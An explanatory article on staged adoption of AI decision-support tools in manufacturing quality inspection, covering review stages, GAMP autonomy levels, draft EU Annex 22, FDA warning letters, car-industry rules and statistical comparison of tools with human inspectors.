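# Staged adoption of AI decision-support tools in manufacturing quality: from parallel comparison to sampled and autonomous use

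## The four stages and the quality decisions they cover

In staged adoption, a manufacturer gives an AI decision-support tool more influence over quality decisions as evidence about its performance builds up. Such a tool is software that proposes or makes quality judgements. At first it runs beside the existing process without affecting it. Later it advises people who check every case. After that, its output takes effect while people check only a fraction of cases, and eventually it may decide alone within limits the manufacturer has set. *Choose the Right Point On the Automation Spectrum*, by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, describes a similar progression for reading X-rays, from a doctor working alone to a machine that makes the diagnosis, and extends it to visual inspection.

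### Quality decisions and their two errors

A quality decision determines whether a factory's product or record meets a stated requirement, and therefore what happens to it next. Many such decisions are based on inspection. The international guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012) defines inspection as assessment "by observation and judgement", with measurement or testing where appropriate.

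The simplest decision is whether to accept a part. An inspector examines a machined ring under a lamp, compares its scratches and dents with what is permitted, and accepts or rejects it. This takes seconds and happens thousands of times a day. Releasing a batch takes longer. In a medicines plant, someone in the quality unit (the department that good manufacturing practice, or GMP, makes responsible for approving or rejecting batches) reads the production record and the laboratory results and decides whether the whole batch may leave. A mistake at this stage affects every vial in the batch. A third decision is how to classify a deviation, which is a departure from the written procedure, such as a mixing step that ran ten minutes too long. An operator describes the deviation, and a reviewer grades its seriousness, which determines how thoroughly the plant investigates.

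A reference decision is the judgement that counts as correct when someone scores the tool or the human. It is harder to establish for a deviation grade than for a ring, which can be re-examined under a microscope if two people disagree about it. Two competent reviewers may read the same deviation report differently, and often no instrument can resolve the disagreement.

All three decisions can go wrong in two ways. A false accept passes a defective item or a faulty record as good. A false reject, which electronics makers name a false call, flags a good item or a sound record as bad. Metrologists call the risk of a false accept consumer's risk and the risk of a false reject producer's risk, after the party that usually bears the loss. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, links missed defects to "quality escapes", meaning bad product that gets out,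 and false alarms to higher production costs and waste. It lists injury, death, lost equipment, scrap, rework and lost customers among the possible results of inspection errors in high-consequence work. The cost of a false reject is usually limited to roughly the price of the part plus the expense of a second inspection, while the cost of a false accept may range from nothing to that of a recall. With deviation reports, a false accept leaves a serious event uninvestigated, and a false reject leads to a week of investigation into a trivial one.

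Reducing either false accepts or false rejects tends to increase the other. Suppose a shaft must measure between 10.00 and 10.10 mm and the gauge is slightly uncertain. If a plant accepts only readings between 10.02 and 10.08 mm, it will accept fewer bad shafts but scrap more good ones. OIML treats the choice of such limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of error. A plant faces the same choice with an AI tool that gives each part a defect score, since someone has to pick the score at which a part fails. If a stricter setting caught two more defective parts a day but rejected 100 more good ones, it would be worthwhile only if one false accept cost more than 50 false rejects. That is easy to believe for a brake component but not for a lunch box lid.

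### A hypothetical line

A hypothetical production line makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 50 (0.5%) are defective and 9,950 are good. Human inspectors catch 80% of the defective parts and wrongly reject 2% of the good ones. The tool catches 90% and wrongly rejects 1%.

| Per day | Inspectors | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts caught, out of 50 | 40 | 45 |
| False accepts | 10 | 5 |
| Good parts passed, out of 9,950 | 9,751 | about 9,850 |
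| False rejects | 199 | about 100 |

None of these numbers comes from a real factory, though the inspectors' catch rate is realistic. See and colleagues give error rates of 20% to 30% as typical of complex inspection tasks. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in which 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect and correctly rejected 85% of the defective ones. The tool's figures rest only on the assumption that it is better on both counts.

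The inspectors miss 20% of defective parts and wrongly reject only 2% of good ones, but because good parts outnumber defective ones by 199 to 1, they make about twenty false rejects for every false accept. Only one in six of the parts they reject is defective. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure because a machine that accepted every part would score 99.5% and ship all 50 defects, while the inspectors score about 97.9% and the tool about 99.0%.

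### The parallel stage

In the parallel stage, also called shadow mode, the inspectors decide as before. The tool judges the same parts, and its outputs go into a log. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes the hospital version and specifies that the decision-makers do not see the outputs.

The log records two judgements on every part. On the hypothetical line, if the mistakes of the tool and the inspectors were unrelated, they would disagree on roughly 300 parts a day, and someone would have to establish who was right. The inspectors could be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half of the discrepancies were human errors. On the same assumption of unrelated mistakes, about one defective part a day would get past both the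 tool and the inspectors, and comparing their judgements would not reveal it.

This stage requires cameras, data connections and expert time, and it saves nothing because the full inspection staff is still at work. It can show how accurate the tool is on the plant's own parts and how many alarms it would raise. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, a position paper on AI agents in smaller companies, expect shadow running to also reveal missing data, fragile links between systems and needless escalations. Their 90-day plan allows 25 days for building a prototype and running it in shadow mode. The plan is not based on field data, and a type of deviation that occurs twice a year would probably not appear in 25 days.

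The parallel stage cannot show how inspectors respond to the tool's verdicts, because they do not see them during that stage. Their response affects the results considerably, as the accuracies in the table show if we again assume that the mistakes are unrelated. If inspectors always follow the tool, the line gets 5 false accepts and about 100 false rejects a day. If they ignore it, the line gets 10 and 199, as before. If they reject a part whenever either they or the tool object, false accepts fall to 1 and false rejects rise to about 297. If they reject a part only when both object, false rejects fall to 2 a day, but 14 defective parts go out, more than the 10 that go out without the tool.

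So the same tool and the same people can produce anything from 1 to 14 false accepts. Their mistakes overlap, since a faint scratch is hard for everybody to detect. Shadow data can measure that overlap, but they can't be used to predict which of the four habits inspectors will adopt, or whether a habit seen on Monday morning will last until the end of a Friday night shift. The inspectors' own accuracy may change too. They may look harder at a part that the tool has flagged, or barely look at one that it has passed. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Poursoltan and colleagues make the same distinction for hospitals, where silent running can establish that a model is valid locally but not that the workflow improves outcomes once people act on its outputs.

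Operators should therefore not see the tool's recommendations during this stage. *AI Maturity Model for GxP Application* (Erdmann, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022), which sets out an earlier scheme for regulated industries, lets a tool running in parallel display its recommendations to operators, but warns that after a prolonged period they may use these results to justify their decisions. At that point the tool is already influencing quality without the checks that would normally accompany such influence.

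### The full-review stage

At this stage, the tool's output is in use, but a person checks and decides every case. This adds data on how long reviews take, which suggestions reviewers accept, and what share of the tool's outputs they change (the override rate).

The override rate is easy to collect but also easy to misread. Koch and Wellbrock take a very high rate as a sign of a poor tool or unclear rules, and a very low one as a sign of either excellent performance or dangerous over-trust. Poursoltan and colleagues make the same point about minimal editing of AI drafts. This is reasoning rather than measurement, but it is hard to fault, because an inspector who checks every part and always agrees with the tool leaves the same record as one who has stopped checking. A plant can tell them apart by slipping known bad parts, called seeded defects, into the flow and counting how many are caught.

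Full review is probably the most expensive stage to run, because the plant pays for the tool and still pays for nearly all the old labour. Reviewers must also be able to do a real review. Koch and Wellbrock describe a reviewer without time, criteria, evidence and the authority to say no as "formally responsible but practically powerless". At this stage, the plant can test whether people with the tool do better than people without it, which shadow running did not settle. The test needs a comparison group, ideally a random one. For example, the plant could randomly choose which shifts see the tool's output, then compare escapes between shifts with and without it.

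### The sampled-review stage

The tool's output now takes effect automatically, and people check a chosen share of cases, called the sampling fraction. The savings start at this stage. With a sampling fraction of 10%, the hypothetical line needs 1,000 human checks a day instead of 10,000.

Information about the tool's errors falls at the same rate. The tool makes 5 false accepts a day, so a random tenth of its decisions includes one every two days on average, and an inspector who catches 80% of defects won't always notice it. The sample can therefore show only slowly whether the tool's error rate has risen now that nobody checks most of its decisions, and errors outside the sample go uncaught.

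For actions that people review afterwards, Poursoltan and colleagues also ask whether reviewers detect errors while they can still be corrected. Sampling parts that are still in the warehouse meets this condition. Sampling last week's shipments gives a decent estimate of the error rate but doesn't protect customers from those errors.

Random sampling also differs from sending people the doubtful cases. In what Ng calls partial automation, the system decides a case itself if its score meets a confidence threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person. This is a sensible use of scarce attention, but the plant will find the tool's high-confidence errors only if people also check a sample of its high-confidence decisions.

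### The autonomous stage

In the autonomous stage, the tool decides without routine human review, within set limits and under monitoring. People still handle the cases the tool passes to them, investigate alarms, and are accountable for the result. This stage needs the least routine labour and the most technical work. According to Erdmann and colleagues, low autonomy puts the burden on the organisation that has to control the outputs, while high autonomy moves it to validation and technical controls.

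Ordinary operation at this stage produces escalation counts, measures of whether inputs still resemble past ones, and customer complaints, but no longer a steady supply of second opinions on the tool's decisions. A plant can quickly see that its tool is escalating twice as many parts as last month, which may point to drift (a change in products, equipment or conditions that makes earlier tests a poor guide to current performance). The plant can't calculate the false-accept rate from the same data, because nobody has examined the accepted parts. It needs separate tests for that, using either seeded defects or the periodic retests on a fixed set of cases that Erdmann and colleagues require of highly autonomous systems.

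A tool does not have to reach the final stage. Poursoltan and colleagues do not consider more automation inherently better, and they expect human review to remain the right long-term arrangement for many uses. Erdmann and colleagues want a tool's stage reassessed continually, with a return to tighter human control if new risks appear. The law also limits how far a manufacturer may remove people from some decisions. A medicines plant could reasonably let a tool sort vials by itself while a person reads every deviation report.

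### The autonomy stages of the GAMP guide

The best-known set of autonomy stages in medicines manufacturing comes from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body. Its *GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence* (ISPE, 2025) covers "GxP" areas, which are subject to good-practice rules for manufacturing, clinical work and similar activities. *The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026), by three leads of the guide, describes the guide's five autonomy stages. These correspond only roughly to the four stages above.

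| GAMP autonomy stage | How the AI works | Nearest of the four stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs in parallel to the process; nobody uses it to make decisions | Parallel |
| 2 | Supports decisions; a person actively decides on every output | Full review |
| 3 | Carries out a step; a human user controls and corrects it | Between full and sampled review |
| 4 | Carries out a step and controls itself; signals users when input or output leaves the specified range | Autonomous |
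| 5 | Carries out a step, and controls and corrects itself | Beyond the autonomous stage as defined here |

The guide grades autonomy by who controls the output rather than by how many outputs a person checks, so it has no stage for sampled review. In the 2022 model that the guide refines, sampling is a safeguard that a company can add at more than one level. Erdmann and colleagues give an example in which a company first runs its system in parallel, then lets it take over with a check on every case, then stops checking every case and may introduce sample checks, and finally lets the system control itself. Sample checks are also among the minimum controls for that last level. A company that places its tool at stage 3 has therefore said little about its workload or exposure to error unless it also gives the sampling fraction.

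The line between stages 2 and 3 is unclear even to specialists, who have placed tools that draft text for a person to check in both stages. Erdmann and colleagues assign stage 2 to software that writes a report for an operator's approval. Stockton and colleagues assign stage 3 to a language model that drafts validation documents for people to verify and refine.

Stage 4, previously a forecast, now has an example. In 2022, Erdmann and colleagues knew of no system in pharmaceutical production at either of the top two levels. Four years later, Stockton and colleagues placed AI-enabled visual inspection of injectable medicines at stage 4, on highly automated lines where machine learning may reduce false rejects by telling real cracks and particles from optical effects. They offer this as an illustration and don't say how many such lines are running.

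## What regulators and industry standards allow

The GAMP guide is advice from an industry body, and a company may depart from it. Medicines makers in the European Union must follow the EU's GMP guidelines, to which regulators are adding an annex on AI. Medicines makers in the United States follow federal regulations that do not specifically address AI, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces these through inspections and warning letters. Makers of car parts answer mainly to their customers, who require certification to a common quality standard. None of these rules uses the four stages, but each affects how far companies may remove people from individual decisions.

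### Draft Annex 22

The European annex is still a draft. The inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), which links national inspectorates. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* (2025) invited comments on it. The draft text, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers AI models in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

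Under the draft, a model is eligible for critical use only if it is static, meaning it doesn't keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs. A camera model with frozen settings qualifies, but a large language model does not, because it usually picks its words partly at random. The draft bars generative AI from critical applications altogether. Companies may use generative AI in non-critical work, but qualified staff remain responsible for making sure its outputs suit the purpose, which in practice keeps it close to the full-review stage.

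These limits depend more on the technology than on the task. If grading deviations counts as critical, a plant could use a conventional text classifier for it but not a language model, however well the language model performed in tests.

Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", requires acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. A plant that has never measured how well its inspectors perform must therefore do so before it can set those criteria. In its comments on the draft, ISPE (2025), which publishes the GAMP guide, proposed the softer wording "equivalent or higher" and pointed out that AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison is possible.

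Neither version covers a tool that makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. Suppose the tool on the hypothetical line caught 45 of the 50 defective parts, while the inspectors caught 40, but rejected 300 good parts, while they rejected 199. The draft lets the company choose its metrics, as long as an expert in the process defines the acceptance criteria and the company approves them before testing starts. A plant could presumably accept more false rejects in return for fewer false accepts if it wrote that down in advance. But a regulatory inspector could also read the clause as forbidding worse performance on either measure.

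The draft's most detailed rules cover test data. Developers may not train the model on the test data and should never have had access to it. If a small organisation can't separate the people who build the model from those with access to the test data, someone who may have seen the data can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The correct answers attached to the data (the reference decisions) need checking to a very high standard, for example by several experts working independently. The test set must also include rare variations and enough data in every subgroup to give statistically meaningful results.

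Disagreements between the tool and the inspectors during the parallel stage are the most useful cases for retraining, but under these rules, a plant that trains on them cannot use them in the final test. The restriction also covers physical objects, so a cracked vial from the training set can't normally reappear in the test set. A plant that wants both a better model and a valid test needs to set aside some parallel-stage cases for testing from the start. If a defect turns up twice a month, collecting enough cases for both purposes could take years.

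### The dispute over clause 10.5

Two clauses cover models that help a person make a decision. Both apply "where the effort to test such model has been diminished", meaning that the company has tested the model less than the annex otherwise requires. Under clause 3.3, the company should include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Under clause 10.5, the company should also keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model, this may imply "a consistent review and/or test of every output from the model".

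In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari interprets the two clauses in draft Annex 22 as letting a company test the model less if it documents and monitors the reviewer's role in the process. He considers the second part harder, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. His interpretation fits the text better than a common summary of it. *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, from the GMP training organisation ECA, repeats both clauses but omits the condition about reduced testing, so operator monitoring appears to be required for every tool that advises a person.

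The draft appears to permit sampled review, and even autonomous use, of a static, deterministic model that has passed the full set of tests. Neither clause requires anyone to review such a model's individual outputs, and the draft elsewhere refers to models that "assist or automate" a task. Some human checking or seeding of defects would still be needed, because another clause requires regular monitoring of the model's performance by its own metrics, which for an inspection tool would normally include missed defects.

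ISPE objects that 10.5 is too prescriptive and fears it will discourage companies from using machine learning. ISPE would rather have automated monitoring flag anomalies to experts, who would review only when necessary. Under its proposed wording, the criticality of the process and the level of testing "should inform the level of review of the output". The proposal retains the record-keeping requirement and the condition about reduced testing, along with a stray phrase about testing every output.

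The legal difference between the two versions is small, since the original also makes the amount of review depend on criticality and testing, which only "may imply" a check of every output. The practical difference may be larger. Under the original, an inspector could treat checking every output as the normal remedy for limited testing, while ISPE's version would make it easier for a plant to defend checking only a sample. A weakness in ISPE's reasoning is that such monitoring can miss the model's confident errors, and a model with little testing is the most likely to have undiscovered errors of that kind.

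Having a person check every output can still miss systematic errors. Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool graded deviations by risk and sent each grade to the quality team for approval. Each grade looked plausible to the person who approved it, but a later review of several months of results showed that one site's deviations were always graded medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this was a packaging site. The model gave lower grades when words from its training data, such as "sterile", were missing, and some of those events should have been graded high risk.

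This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, without figures. Still, the mechanism is believable, and neither version of 10.5 would have caught the error, though other clauses in the draft might have. The draft requires companies to divide cases into subgroups where applicable, for example by site. It also requires them to monitor whether inputs still resemble those the model was meant for, and to assess whether any change in the process calls for a retest. The client's remedy was to require a formal change assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on.

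ISPE's broader complaint is about the word "critical". The draft does not explain what a "direct impact" is, and it sorts every use into one of two classes. ISPE wants a graded scale of risk and suggests that the EMA consider the FDA's.

### Where the draft stands

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments before it closed on 7 October 2025. Many commenters opposed excluding whole classes of models, and the EMA has reopened that question. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, told O'Connell (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026) that the drafters have to decide whether to stop sorting models by whether they are deterministic and instead consider the impact on product quality and patient safety, and how a company can reduce the risks.

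The EMA planned a two-day workshop to gather evidence, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed one for the drafting group on 1 July. The EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* workshop page (2026) lists the questions it put to experts, several of which concern "guardrails", technical measures that block or flag bad outputs. The EMA asked what human oversight is still necessary once guardrails are in place, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. A yes to the second question would permanently limit some uses.

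The EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) included a separate session on human oversight. It assigned all six topics to speakers from industry associations, including Martin Heitmann of ISPE, who co-wrote the paper on the GAMP stages. The open session was therefore likely to favour a wider scope for AI, though the second day was for regulators only. The EMA expects a report from the workshop.

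ECA's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the working group is due to give the Commission a final text of the annex by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. Bhandari's column, dated 4 November 2026, still treats the annex as a consultation draft. For a company planning around the annex now, the static-model rule is probably the part most likely to change. The comparison with the existing process and the independence of test data look less likely to change, since ISPE accepts both in principle and mostly disputes the details.

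### The Purolea letter

The FDA's best-known statement on human review comes from a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), in a case that had little to do with product inspection. In October 2025, FDA investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building of Purolea, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The letter also has a section on the inappropriate use of AI. The firm had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. When investigators said the firm had not validated its manufacturing process, it replied that the AI agent had never told it this was required.

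The FDA concluded that firms must review AI-drafted documents for accuracy and compliance, and that Purolea's failure to do so broke 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. The same would apply if a consultant or an intern had written the drafts. The FDA also concluded, much more broadly, that if Purolea resumes production and uses AI to help with GMP activities, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

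An FDA warning letter concerning herpes products was the fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). It is believed to be the first to name AI misuse as a GMP deficiency (Manufacturing Chemist, 2026). AI remains permissible in GMP work, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), and an attorney who spoke to Eglovitch (2026) for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* took a similar view.

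Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), then repeated the broad version in public. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), an article by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, quotes his remarks as reported by the trade publication Inside Health Policy. Davis called AI a legitimate aid but said an expert from the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any AI agent's output "before it can be acted upon". He added that the FDA would treat over-reliance as a violation.

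Read literally, this rules out both sampled review and autonomous use, but the regulations themselves are less restrictive. A warning letter addresses one company's conduct, and an official's remark is not a regulation.

### Machines that already reject vials alone

Automated inspection machines have long rejected vials of injectable medicine without a person checking each result. On a line running at 300 vials a minute, a member of the quality unit would have a fifth of a second to approve each result. If the FDA's statement covered these machines, adding a neural network to the camera would make this established practice illegal.

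Under 21 CFR 211.68, manufacturers may use automatic, mechanical or electronic equipment, including computers, that performs its function satisfactorily. They must routinely calibrate, inspect or check it under a written programme and keep records. The rule also lets automated equipment replace one of the two people who would otherwise perform and check certain steps, such as weighing out components, as long as one person checks that the equipment worked properly.

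The regulations on labelling go further, and in one case require more checking when people inspect labels than when a machine does. For some types of label, a manufacturer may use electronic equipment to examine every container for the correct label. If people do this examination by eye on hand-applied labels, a second person must verify it independently.

Section 211.22 gives the quality unit authority to approve or reject materials, finished products, procedures and specifications. It doesn't require the unit to look at every vial. On an automated line, the unit can exercise that authority by approving the machine's validation, the reject settings it applies and the procedure for testing it, and then reviewing the batch record before release. European rules on sterile products are similar. Annex 1 of the EU guidelines, revised in 2022, requires automated inspection to be at least as good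 as manual inspection. It also requires manufacturers to test the machine with representative defects before start-up and at intervals during the batch.

For inspection, there is little real conflict. The Purolea letter cites 211.22 and 211.100 (production procedures) but not 211.68, and its examples are procedures and specifications. Purolea's quality unit had to approve those documents whoever wrote them, but a camera's inspection result for a single vial is a different kind of output. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) supports this approach, treating AI as a GMP control that a company must justify and defend like any other.

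The argument is incomplete because the letter does not define "AI agent". The term suggests software that answers questions and drafts documents, but it might also cover an AI camera.

The argument is also weaker for records than for vials. The regulations require the quality unit to review production records before it releases a batch, so a tool that read the records and released the batch by itself would take over a duty the rules give to people. Grading a deviation falls in between, and a medicines plant could defend a tool that sorts deviations into a queue for human review much more easily than one that closes minor deviations without human review.

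### Whether review may shrink as reliability grows

Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green note that the FDA's statements leave open whether a tool needs less review as its validated reliability increases. They think such a standard might encourage innovation. Without clarity, they expect quality staff to avoid reducing review because they could be held responsible for violations. That prediction seems right, since a reviewer who goes from checking every record to checking one in ten saves the company money but takes on the personal risk if something goes wrong.

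The regulations partly support sampled review. Under 211.68, manufacturers must check the data that go into and come out of their computer systems for accuracy, and the degree and frequency of those checks depend on the system's complexity and reliability. Sampled review rests on the same principle, which has been law for decades. However, the FDA wrote the rule for computers that store formulas and carry out calculations, where a correct output is usually a matter of fact. The rule is a fair argument for checking fewer of a camera's readings once the camera has proved reliable, but it is less persuasive for a tool that judges how serious a deviation is, because competent reviewers may disagree about the right answer.

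The same article describes ways the FDA could reduce the uncertainty. CDER plans new draft guidance, which might describe acceptable validation. The agency could also set up a voluntary programme to assess AI tools, as it has for tools used in drug development, so that manufacturers would not each have to validate the same product from scratch. The lawyers think the FDA is unlikely to regulate the tools directly, though it has set a precedent by licensing the reagents that manufacturers use to test for bacterial toxins.

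The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) sets out a way to match evidence to risk. It has seven steps for establishing a model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its output for a particular use. The company defines the question the model will help answer, defines the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to test the model, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. If it is not, the company can gather more evidence, add other controls or reduce the model's part in the decision.

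Risk in this framework has two components. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence behind a decision. Decision consequence is how bad the result would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA expects stronger evidence as the combined risk rises. One of its examples is a camera system that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence is serious because a wrong fill could harm a patient. But the plant also measures the volume in a sample of vials before release, which lowers the model's influence.

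The framework explains why each stage of adoption needs more evidence than the one before, even when the software does not change. The tool has no influence on decisions in the parallel stage, but under sampled review its output alone determines most of them. The consequence of an error stays the same, because a cracked vial is equally dangerous whether a person or the tool passes it.

A company could claim that a tool has low influence simply because a person signs off every output. If that person almost always follows the tool, its influence is close to that of an autonomous tool, and the company should have similarly strong evidence for it. A company that relies on its reviewers to keep the risk down should be able to show that they catch the tool's mistakes, for instance by testing them with seeded defects.

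The framework addresses AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it applies only by analogy to a tool that sorts a plant's internal deviation reports. It also gives no figure for how much evidence is enough. European regulators reason similarly about process models. EMA's *Preliminary QIG considerations regarding pharmaceutical process models* distinguishes models that work alongside related measurements from models that work without them, and considers the frequency of any extra monitoring, the model's performance and the possible consequence of an incorrect decision. None of these texts forbids reducing review, and two of them give a reason to allow it. But until the FDA qualifies its statement about "any output", a US medicines maker takes a regulatory risk if it reduces review on that basis for anything other than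 equipment that 211.68 plainly covers.

### Car-industry rules on changing an inspection method

Car-parts suppliers face no comparable argument about AI agents. Their common standard, IATF 16949 (2016), comes from a group of carmakers and trade associations. It does not limit the types of model a plant can use or require a person to approve each verdict. Under the standard, replacing an inspector with an AI camera counts as a change to how the plant checks its product, and the customer often makes the final decision.

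The change begins with the control plan, which lists what the plant checks on each part, how, and how often. The supplier must review the plan when a change affects measurement, analyse the risks, and validate the change before introducing it. Customers can require notice and written approval first. The industry's manual for the *Production Part Approval Process* lists a new inspection technique among the changes a supplier must report, even if the limits for a good part stay the same. The manual calls for evidence that the new method gives results equivalent to the old one, much as clause 4.3 does for medicines.

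The standard also requires measurement system analysis, a statistical study of how much an inspection method's own errors affect its results. For pass-or-fail inspection, the industry's reference manual describes a study in which several inspectors each judge the same set of parts, often 50, several times without knowing their earlier answers. The manual gives these guidelines for judging an inspector:

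| Measure | Acceptable | Marginal | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts judged correctly | 90% or more | 80% or more | Below 80% |
| Defective parts passed | 2% or less | 5% or less | Above 5% |
| Good parts rejected | 5% or less | 10% or less | Above 10% |

The hypothetical tool would fail these guidelines because it passes 10% of defective parts. The inspectors it replaces, who pass 20%, and the Sandia inspectors, who passed 15%, would also fail. A tool can therefore be clearly better than the current process and still be unacceptable as a measurement system. Some of the shortfall may come from the choice of parts, since borderline scratches produce far more errors than missing holes. The supplier can use other methods or criteria if the customer agrees, and may have to for difficult visual defects.

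Such a small study also measures the miss rate only coarsely. If 20 of the 50 parts are defective and the camera judges each of them three times, it has 60 chances to miss a defect. One miss gives a rate of 1.7%, which is acceptable, and two give 3.3%, which is marginal. Judging one part three times also provides less information than judging three different parts, because a static model tends to repeat its mistake when it sees the same part in the same position and light.

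Once the tool is running, a plant that uses the camera as an error-proofing device must test it for failure, and must control and verify any known bad parts used in the test. The standard also sets the acceptance level at zero defects when a plant samples parts on a pass-or-fail basis, which could make sampled review disruptive. The hypothetical line has 5 false accepts a day. If inspectors sample 10% of the accepted parts and catch 80% of the defects in the sample, they would find at least one bad part on about one day in three. If the plant treats each day's output as a lot, it would have to hold and sort that lot each time.

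Suppliers must also list the approved backup for each inspection method and manage any switch to it. If the backup for an AI camera is inspection by eye, the supplier needs enough trained inspectors to run the line when the camera fails, even after they stop doing routine checks.

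## How to compare the tool with human inspectors

In the parallel stage, a plant can compare the tool with its inspectors part by part. The quality of the comparison depends on how the plant sets it up before logging the first part. On most lines, the small number of defective parts also limits what the plant can learn.

### Setting up the comparison

People need to agree on what counts as a defect before anyone compares their judgements. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI agents based on quality-improvement projects, includes a factory where people accept or reject circuit boards by eye. Several inspectors judged the same boards against an agreed answer key. Their agreement was only 0.44 on kappa, a scale where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. After the factory rewrote its accept and reject criteria, a repeat study gave 1.00. A perfect score on boards set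 aside for such studies probably overstates how well inspectors agree in normal work. Still, if the factory had installed a camera before the rewrite, it would have blamed the camera for many disagreements caused by vague criteria.

The tool also has to check every part the inspectors check. Inspectors normally pull rejects off the line, so a camera mounted after them would miss the parts they caught. The plant can mount it upstream, provided the camera doesn't remove anything itself. Each part needs a serial number or a tray position so that the log can match the two judgements. Each judgement should be made without access to the other. The software version and the score at which the tool rejects a part should stay fixed throughout. The FDA's guidance on studies of diagnostic tests addresses the same statistical problem in medicine. It recommends testing the final version of a device with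 several users and across the conditions expected in use. For a factory, that means ordinary inspectors on all shifts.

When the tool and the inspector disagree, a panel of experts makes the reference decision. The panel should not know which judgement came from the tool. Mixing in some parts on which the two agreed makes the source harder to guess, and the plant needs reference decisions on some of those parts anyway. The panel should also use a better method than looking at the same photograph again, such as a microscope or a leak test. According to the FDA, repeating either of the original methods gives no useful information about which one was right.

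A panel can miss the same defects as the inspectors. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and others arbitrate when the two disagree. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with AI on past images from about 45,600 women. Pairs of readers arbitrated, and the researchers checked the results against cancers found over 39 months. The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged. Of those cancers, 80 had been found only later, either between screenings or at the next round. The readers' decisions were partly understandable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a known cancer location. But without the follow-up, most of the 93 would have looked like false alarms. A factory should therefore cut open some of the parts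 that the tool flagged but the panel cleared, or track them through warranty returns.

Before the test starts, the plant should write down which measure decides the result, how many defective parts the test needs, and how it will count parts for which the tool gives an unclear result. The FDA advises against dropping unclear results and suggests calculating performance twice, once with them as positives and once as negatives. *Semiautomatic dimensional screening of plastic scintillator cubes using image analysis and robotics* (2026), which tested a machine that measures small plastic cubes for particle detectors, re-examined doubtful cubes and counted any still doubtful as defective. Counting them this way is fair if the plant will scrap such parts. If a person will inspect them instead, the plant should report how many there are, because inspecting them takes labour.

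### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose the hypothetical line runs the comparison for two days, and 100 of the 20,000 parts are defective. As before, the inspectors have a catch rate of 80% and a false-reject rate of 2%, and the tool has a catch rate of 90% and a false-reject rate of 1%. But now both miss a few of the same defects.

| | Defective parts | Good parts | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|
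| Both reject | 75 | 4 | 79 |
| Only the inspectors reject | 5 | 394 | 399 |
| Only the tool rejects | 15 | 195 | 210 |
| Both accept | 5 | 19,307 | 19,312 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

At first the plant has only the last column. The tool and the inspectors agree on 19,391 parts, or 97.0%. That is lower than the 97.6% agreement the inspectors would have with the machine that accepts every part, which also beat the tool on overall accuracy.

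Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that two judges would reach if they rejected parts at random at their own usual rates:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The inspectors reject 2.39% of all parts and the tool rejects 1.445%, so pₑ is 0.0239 × 0.01445 + 0.9761 × 0.98555, or 0.9623. Kappa is then (0.9696 − 0.9623) / (1 − 0.9623), or about 0.19, compared with 0 for the machine that accepts every part.

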